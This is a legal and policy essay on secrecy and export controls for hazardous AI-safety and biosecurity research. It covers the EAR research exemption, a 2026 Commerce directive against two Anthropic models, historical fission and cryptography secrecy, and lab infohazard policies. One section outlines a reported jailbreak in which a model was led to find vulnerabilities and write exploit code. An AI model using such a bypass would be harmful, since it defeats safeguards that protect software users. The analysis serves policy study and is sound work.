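Fundamental research needs its own exemption because results exist for months before publication. The EAR exempt technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and haven't accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". A sponsor may still review a manuscript to protect a patent or remove its own confidential data. The exemption doesn't cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research. A developer that gives a university team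 confidential controlled data may therefore need a licence for the team's foreign members, even if the team plans to publish everything it finds.

Export controls exempt some confidential sharing by computer security researchers but have no equivalent exemption for biology. The Commerce Department controls technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The control doesn't apply to reporting vulnerabilities to those who can fix them, or to exchanging information needed to respond to an attack.

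### When a team withholds results for safety

Suppose a university team in Boston is testing whether a commercial model can help someone produce a pathogen on the Commerce Department's control list. A private foundation pays for the work. The team includes an American professor and a Chinese doctoral student on a visa. Before the work starts, the university and the foundation agree that the team will publish its success rates but never release transcripts containing a workable protocol.

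The success rates cause no difficulty, because nobody can produce anything with them and the team intends to publish them.

The protocol is a harder case. If it only repeats what is already in print, the exemption for published information covers it. If the model has supplied a crucial step that nobody has published, the team needs the fundamental research exemption, because Commerce controls the technology required to produce listed pathogens and generally requires a licence for every foreign country. The team's agreement with the foundation is an obstacle to claiming that exemption.

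The professor could argue that the team accepted the restriction for safety, which is neither a proprietary nor a national security reason. This argument has some appeal because no agency asked for secrecy, but officials would almost certainly call the biological attack the team fears a matter of national security. Even if the professor wins that argument, the exemption covers only technology that the researchers intend to publish. Under a note to the rule, technology within the EAR's scope becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher or institution decides to restrict it, as the team has done with the protocol.

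The professor would therefore probably need a licence before showing those transcripts to the student. The student couldn't safely run the test sessions either, because the protocol might appear on the screen. If the team had planned to publish everything and found the dangerous step unexpectedly, the student's earlier reading would probably have been lawful, and the problem would begin when the team decided to withhold the step. ITAR is stricter about such agreements. A university loses that exemption if it accepts any restriction, for any reason, on publishing the project's results, although this matters only if the results include data on munitions.

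The team could solve its licensing problem under the EAR by posting the protocol online, but the agreement exists to prevent that. It would be better to test the model on a harmless relative of the pathogen, although this would measure something slightly different, or to ask Commerce for a licence or an advisory opinion. Commerce could remove much of the uncertainty for such teams by stating publicly how it treats a project that publishes its findings but withholds a small dangerous part.

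### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the control list under a new number, ECCN 4E091. The new entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need three months to perform that many.

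The Bureau focused on weights because developers often publish a model's basic design, or others can reconstruct it more easily than they can train new weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights to anyone abroad, including in allied countries, because every copy abroad adds some risk of theft or diversion. Officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. The Bureau still wanted to allow some transfers, since American developers may have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

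The control did not cover open weights, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the model's weights, just as the Boston team could by publishing its protocol.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. Officials complained that the framework "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Harvard Law Review treats the framework as rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference has little practical effect for now, but Commerce could revive an unenforced rule more easily than one it had formally removed.

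No comparable standing control on weights has replaced it. The general restrictions still apply, so a company can't knowingly send its weights to a Chinese military intelligence agency. Beyond that, the government has relied on the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 and, in Anthropic's case, on a private letter.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

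Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, citing Fortune, reports that the company had 90 minutes to act.

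The restriction applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government's reasons came out piecemeal. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got around its safeguards. The official added that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. Other accounts name Fable as the jailbroken model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".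 According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), CNN learned that the company claiming the jailbreak was Amazon.

Officials may also have had a different concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that they objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners they considered too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An export control suits that concern much better than it suits a jailbreak, which an American could exploit as easily as a foreigner.

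Anthropic complied with the directive but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a standard this strict would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

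Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples didn't reveal any unusual ability. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have achieved by developing the technique further, and Anthropic had a stake in the result because it had lost two products over the issue. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave some outside support. After reviewing Amazon's paper, she told the Wall Street Journal "it's not a jailbreak", according to IBTimes UK.

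Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believed a bypass would put serious hacking abilities in foreign hands, it made sense to stop access first and examine the technical evidence afterwards. That reasoning can justify a suspension of a few days, but it doesn't explain why officials gave the company no written evidence when they imposed it.

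On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable 5 remained under control. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

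Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned the next day. Lutnick said in his announcement that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although Executive Order 14409, signed four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

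BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that assessment was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing unit. The public hasn't seen any CAISI assessment that supported the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Kessler also warned other developers that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary pathway.

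### Did Commerce have the authority?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often sends these letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China. Kessler testified that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

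Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the section against every foreign person. Applied that broadly, the section covers people with no apparent connection to military intelligence, such as programmers at a Canadian hospital.

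It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

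Commerce could answer that access lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule covers the source code and exempts the finished program. The comparison is a good one. Distillation also takes far more questions than most customers ask, so limits on unusually heavy use would address it more precisely than a ban based on nationality.

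Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers the government a better argument. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon. The user plainly receives the answer, so nobody has to decide whether access alone is a release. But this theory covers particular answers, while Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't keep such answers from foreign users. This theory is also more worrying for safety researchers, because it would apply to a dangerous answer from any model, including one that no official letter has mentioned.

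According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software because so many people had access to Fable. That seems optimistic because, although hundreds of millions of people could use the model, Anthropic had never let the public copy it.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The legal question would then stay open at least until Commerce issues another such directive.

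Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that need control before the department has written a permanent entry. Commerce would have to publish the technical features that brought a model under control, so every developer could see the rule and outsiders could argue about whether it made sense.

### A safety team with foreign members

A US company might have five people testing a new model for dangerous abilities: two Americans, a French citizen with permanent residency, and an Indian and a Canadian on work visas. Under a directive like Lutnick's, the Americans and the permanent resident could continue, but the two visa holders would need a licence even to type a question.

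Closing the other two colleagues' accounts isn't enough to keep them away, because people can also reach a model indirectly through internal tools and automated agents, as National Law Review points out. If the team's scoring program calls the restricted model, the Canadian might trigger a deemed export by starting a test run. Lutnick's directive controlled the models themselves, so it probably didn't cover reading old transcripts, but a transcript that contained listed technology could still need a licence. Many company lawyers would tell both colleagues to stay away from everything until someone had checked.

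This could delay the repair that officials wanted. Rozenshtein warns that nationality rules may shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. They were barred from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days, during which the company designed, trained and tested its new classifier. Anthropic still finished the classifier, but it hasn't said how many safety staff were affected or how much faster the work would have gone with them.

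Outside testing also became harder. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before launch. A foreign government agency is a foreign person under the EAR, so its staff would have needed a licence to examine the disputed bypass. Independent American researchers couldn't try the model either, because Anthropic had shut it off for everyone. For more than two weeks, the people able to test the government's claim were mostly those already involved in the dispute.

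The withdrawal applied only to these two models. Homeland Security News Wire cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models generally, until companies objected. It recommends published rules for vetting foreign staff according to risk, and notes that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the directive had told security agencies to help AI companies with vetting. Vetting by risk would be much better than restricting access by nationality, because an adversary can recruit an American and most foreign researchers pose no particular threat. But vetting would take time, so it would help only if companies could complete it before an emergency.

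The EU's dual-use regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so the same team's access to controlled technology would depend mainly on where each member is. A laboratory in Paris would need authorisation to email controlled technology to a French colleague in Boston. Helping a visitor who lives outside the EU can also require authorisation, but only if the help relates to certain military uses or weapons of mass destruction. The regulation exempts basic scientific research only if the work is not aimed mainly at a practical goal. A Paris version of the Boston pathogen study might well fail that test, whether or not the team had promised to keep the protocol secret.

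## Voluntary secrecy among researchers

The Boston team promised to keep its protocol secret, though no law required it. The university and the foundation agreed to this because they thought publication would be dangerous. Two earlier attempts by scientists at voluntary secrecy, over nuclear fission and cryptography, show what it needs to work.

### The fission pact

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps make a bomb possible. By mid-March, teams at Columbia University and in Paris had both found that splitting uranium releases new neutrons.

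Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working with the Columbia team, wanted to keep further results from Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's plan, in which authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington also agreed to cooperate.

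Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris rejected the proposal about a week after receiving it. The team had already published its first result, and an inaccurate American news release suggested that the main facts were public. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others broke it, the team might lose the credit and the money for its work on nuclear power. On April 22 *Nature* printed the team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible and helped start official research in Britain and Germany.

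A second attempt at secrecy went better. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but kept it secret after a senior colleague at Columbia also asked. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper describing how a reactor could make the element later called plutonium. But two Berkeley physicists hadn't seen that the first step of Turner's process was connected with fission, so they reported it in a letter that the *Physical Review* printed in June.

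Protests about the Berkeley letter helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Wartime government secrecy later replaced this voluntary system, and in 1946 the Atomic Energy Act made secrecy permanent.

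Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because Germany was defeating France at the time, and few physicists still needed persuading. He also needed agreement only from the editors, whereas Szilard had needed it from every laboratory.

Weart thinks publication of the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. This is probably the best historical case for voluntary secrecy, but the secrecy's effect depended on a German mistake that nobody at Columbia could have predicted.

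### Reviewing cryptography papers

Encryption was almost entirely a government speciality until the 1970s, when academic researchers began to invent strong methods of their own. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use them. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, had tried to avoid conflict by asking the agency which topics to stay away from, but its staff wouldn't tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law restricting cryptographic research. When that failed, he turned to voluntary review.

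Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) describes a procedure for reviewing manuscripts that a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel had designed. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to follow the advice.

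By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it had settled both cases with the authors. It still worried that a major breakthrough might slip past a voluntary system. George Davida, who had received a secrecy order on his own encryption device, was the only member of the group to oppose the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from practical knowledge, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review.

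The procedure lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had already identified the conditions it depended on: the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of them worked together, there were fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency had the expertise to judge them. AI research meets none of the first three conditions. AI researchers can also post papers online without an editor, so a committee like Breit's would have no obvious place to intervene.

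### What makes information hazardous

AI researchers often call dangerous knowledge an "infohazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types it describes are especially relevant to AI safety.

| Type | What spreads | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | A working protocol that a model produced for growing a pathogen |
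| Idea hazard | A general idea without the details | The discovery that a certain training method makes models much better at hacking |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on something already known | A study showing which published attack helps novices most |

Redacting details helps with a data hazard but does little about the other two. Secrecy can create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

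Bostrom also classifies hazards by the kind of harm. In an enemy hazard, the information strengthens someone who threatens us. In a competitiveness hazard, it strengthens a rival, and the loss of a company's intellectual property is a special case. A company that withholds a training method may be worried about either, and outsiders can't tell which from the secrecy alone.

### How AI organisations have done it

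The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that for many years worked mainly on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

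MIRI's main worry was that a better understanding of AI might also help people build more powerful systems. Some of its discoveries might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. MIRI thought it should publish discoveries of that kind widely. Others might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was needed to develop machine learning. A discovery of that kind could have dangerous consequences years later, and MIRI thought it could rarely tell the two kinds apart in advance.

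MIRI's secrecy policy allowed exceptions. If everyone on a project thought a result should obviously be public, they could release it with little procedure, and one researcher who joined the institute kept his work public by default. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall. In December 2020 the institute announced that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy work and public communication its priorities.

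Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in 2022, published much more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The rules cover only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI, and explicitly exclude information that would merely embarrass the company.

| Grade | Who may know | What it takes to relax the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written access list | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
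| Private | Named groups, such as the company or another safety organisation | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and the company assumes it can't take information back |

The coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Project members can share a particular fact more widely if they all agree in writing. To add someone to a secret project, a member consults the project leader and gives the others a chance to object. The coordinator settles any disagreement and can veto even a unanimous choice.

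Conjecture said it used access lists because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. Staff therefore share secrets only with people who need them, and preferably in conversation. Avoiding written records makes leaks less likely but also makes it harder to reconstruct how a project reached its conclusion.

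Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* noted in 2018 that OpenAI's charter said safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after outside researchers had studied the risks and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

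Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 and keeping a useful model from academics. The company replied that delaying the full release gave people time to prepare and gave developers practice before the stakes rose. The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle the dispute, because it could mean either that the model was harmless or that the delay worked. OpenAI also couldn't prevent others from releasing similar models. In August 2019, about six months after the announcement, two graduate students at Brown University released their own model of the same size.

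The largest developers have published less about how they review research. Anthropic has said it considers no research area automatically safe to publish and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had added approval steps and a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers on generative AI. By comparison, Hong and colleagues' 2026 biology study named its outside advisory board, so readers know who authorised publication. Some researchers publish their findings but share biological methods only with approved users.

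### Contracts, trade secrets and motives

A researcher who breaks a norm of secrecy may lose colleagues' trust, and one who breaks a contract can also be dismissed and sued. Conjecture asks its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, but it relies mainly on reputation when it shares secrets with other organisations. Relying on reputation works only while the field is small enough for people to know who can be trusted.

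Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because competitors don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue someone who improperly takes or reveals such information. Deliberate theft can also be a crime. The law doesn't stop others from discovering the information independently. It suits a training method much better than a pathogen protocol, which a nonprofit may want to hide so that nobody uses it.

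Companies can also use contracts to suppress criticism that would not help an attacker. In May 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that, under its exit documents, former employees could lose their vested shares if they disparaged the company. It said it had never taken anyone's shares and would release former employees from those terms. A rule against disparagement is hard to justify as a safety measure, because it covers opinions and public facts as well as dangerous details.

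Often both motives are present. In 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. An outsider can't read the company's mind but can look at how it behaves:

- A company worried about attackers should be willing to share results confidentially with a rival's safety team, whereas one worried about competition would not.
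- Safety secrecy usually has a condition for ending it, such as a repaired flaw. A fixed embargo on all "strategic" papers looks more commercial.
- If a company withholds a method as too dangerous but sells a product that gives customers the same ability, the safety explanation is weak.
- A company that hides dangerous details should still be able to publish embarrassing totals, such as how often its safeguards failed.

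None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a company might refuse to share with a rival because the rival has poor security. A pattern across many decisions is more informative, especially if the company withholds unflattering results but publishes flattering ones that are just as detailed.

### Deciding whether to publish one result

A team that finds a new way past the safeguards of several commercial models has to weigh the harm attackers could do with the method against the harm developers could prevent if they knew about it. The team also needs to estimate how soon someone else would find the same method.

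Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start charitable projects, reviewed earlier writing on whether to publish or withhold information. According to its review, a team should first consider how much effect the information could have. If the effect is small, the team can publish normally. If it is large, the team should then consider how rare the information would be without its work. When others already know it or soon will, controlling dangerous uses makes more sense than hiding the information.

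A simple model makes the role of rediscovery clearer. Suppose other people would find and publish the result at a constant average rate of λ times per year. The average wait until the first of them does so is then 1/λ years. Let *h* be the expected harm per year if attackers have the result, *b* the harm per year that defenders could prevent with it, and *c* the one-off cost of secrecy, such as losing outside checks. The average net benefit of withholding is

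(*h* − *b*)/λ − *c*.

Suppose a team sets *h* at 10, *b* at 4 and *c* at 3, in its own units of harm. If it expects others to find the result in three months on average (λ = 4), it should publish, because withholding gains only 1.5, which is less than *c*. If the average wait is two years (λ = 0.5), it should withhold, because the gain is 12. The two options are equally good at six months. If defenders would benefit more than attackers, *h* − *b* is negative and the team should publish whatever the value of λ.

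The team could also withhold the method for a limited time while developers repair their models. The chance that someone else finds it within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. For a three-month repair, this chance is 63% if λ is 4 per year and 12% if λ is 0.5 per year. At the higher rate, the developers should probably hurry or limit the affected feature until the repair is ready.

These estimates are fragile, and λ is usually the hardest part to guess. Teams at Columbia and in Paris found the fission neutrons within weeks of each other, while the Germans did not correct their mistake about carbon in time to use it. Experts may also overestimate how obvious their own discovery is. Nonlinear warns that technically available information may not be widely known, noting that poisoning medicine capsules was possible long before publicity led to a series of cases. λ rises with the number of teams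 working on a problem, so 20 teams that would each find a result once a decade give a combined λ of 2 per year.

The model also assumes that whoever rediscovers the method publishes it. An attacker would keep it secret, and defenders would remain unprepared while the attacks continued. This is a reason to tell the affected developers privately even when the team decides not to publish.

### Why one mistaken release is enough

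One team's careful decision to withhold a result may not keep it secret if other teams know it too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a group can act alone, the group will act more often than it should, even if every member wants only the common good. The member who most underestimates the harm is the one most likely to act. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner has often overestimated the item's value and paid too much.

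If *N* teams hold a result that should stay secret, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each of *N* = 20 teams independently has a probability *p* = 0.05 of wrongly disclosing the secret, the probability that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

The formula assumes that the teams err independently, but they read the same papers and face similar pressure to publish, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If they all made the same judgement every time, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 5%. If they made the same judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 35%. The teams also won't all be equally careful, and one reckless team can add more risk than the other nineteen.

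The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists three remedies in its entry on the problem: a group decision procedure, discussion before anyone acts, and a norm of deferring to the rest of the group. In June 2019 Leahy, then a student in Germany, announced that he had built a copy of the full GPT-2 model and would release it. After discussing it with OpenAI and others, he decided not to. His restraint achieved little because others could do the same work, and the Brown students released their own copy two months later.

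Voting would make wrongful releases rarer, but every voter has to know the secret. If each of 20 voters has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 64%. A small panel is better. If three of five reviewers must approve a release and each wrongly approves 5% of the time, the panel makes that mistake about once in 860 cases, provided the reviewers judge independently. This protects the secret only if every team that already holds it accepts the panel's decision.

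Requiring unanimity creates the opposite error. If all 20 teams must consent and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, they will block 64% of harmless papers. Conjecture's rules have this weakness because every project member must agree before a secret project becomes private or a private one becomes public, so an objection is more likely on larger projects. A majority rule with an appeal would be better, and the cryptography procedure had such an appeal.

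A general habit of deferring to the group has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support such a habit. People who publish against the wishes of their peers are sometimes right, and a group may suppress a finding because it is unwelcome. Deference is therefore easier to defend for a pathogen protocol, where a mistake could kill many people and can't be undone, than for evidence that a company's safeguards don't work.

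### Effects on research quality and trust

MIRI believed that secrecy would improve its research. Its staff reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats because they didn't have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share. They also spent less time explaining half-finished thoughts to outsiders. These reports are plausible, but they describe how the researchers felt about their work and don't establish that their ideas were any better.

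MIRI also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less scientific feedback, find it harder to recruit staff and collaborate, and give donors less evidence on which to judge it. Other researchers might also duplicate its work. MIRI reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected to hire more, but most of that period came before it announced the policy, so the hires are weak evidence of the policy's effect on recruitment.

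Critics think secrecy does its damage slowly. An essay summarised by Nonlinear argues that secrecy keeps outside experts from pointing out flaws, and that staff then settle technical disputes through internal politics. Managers who don't have to justify decisions to outsiders may also tolerate more waste and corruption. The essay recommends secrecy only as a rare, short-term measure. Corey Wood, who compiled the summaries, objected that the essay gave no examples and that private companies develop products in secret without failing in this way. Another commenter, Florian Dorner, replied that profits give companies a test of success that governments lack. Safety research has a similar problem, because a company can profit from a product without learning whether its secret safety work was any good.

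Open research on hard problems often fails too, so the failure of MIRI's programme doesn't prove the critics right. But outsiders can't examine most of the work to find out why it failed, and other researchers may repeat its mistakes. In 2018 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's policy would be useful partly because the field would see what such a step leads to. The secrecy has made that lesson much harder to draw. MIRI could have helped by publishing a list of its abandoned approaches, except any it still considered dangerous.

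Secrecy can also strain the people who keep it. Conjecture warned staff that being unable to discuss their work could be emotionally hard on them, especially since many socialised mainly with colleagues. It also saw this as a security problem, because stressed or isolated employees are more likely to reveal secrets. The company named two employees staff could confide in, and considered giving projects a trusted supporter who would know only the outline of the work.

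In cryptography, the NSA damaged trust through its actions outside the review procedure. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the agency's review of conference papers and similar restrictions had provoked conflict with academics. Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of a widely used encryption system, refused an offer of NSA funding because he feared the agency would classify his work. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had weakened a national encryption standard. Declassified documents later revealed that the agency had pressed IBM to shorten the standard's key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two had settled on 56 as a compromise. A 56-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values as a 64-bit key, so it is much easier to find by trying them all.

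The researchers had their own interests too, and Hellman later admitted to Corrigan-Gibbs that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right. Inman also changed his mind. Foreign governments had adopted the new encryption more slowly than he feared, while poor security had let thieves steal designs for the F-35 fighter jet. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect American information.

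## Studies of biological and other weapons uplift

Most biological uplift studies fall in the voluntary tier because the other three rarely apply. No statute makes biological information classified as soon as it is created, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon designs. The best-known trials have private funders, so the government usually has no grounds to classify the results or mark them as CUI. Export controls matter only if a study produces listed technology that a foreign person might receive. This is rare because novices spend most of their time on standard methods that textbooks already explain.

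Federal agencies haven't always agreed on when biological research should be classified. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security called for "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and weapons of mass destruction, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Two agencies might therefore have classified the same result differently.

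### Rules that can still apply

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which aimed to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, stopped accepting applications for this work on May 7. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that nobody yet knew whether the categories in earlier policies would remain in use.

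The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, replaced the 2024 policy and moved from a list of pathogens to a judgement of risk. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project only might produce such a result, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it.

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". This exception covers research in listed countries and research abroad by listed institutions or people. The policy would normally allow a study like the one by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in which novices worked only at computers. The laboratory rules would apply if a team planned to build what the software designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk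 life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials chose to monitor AI in this field rather than ban its use in hazardous projects.

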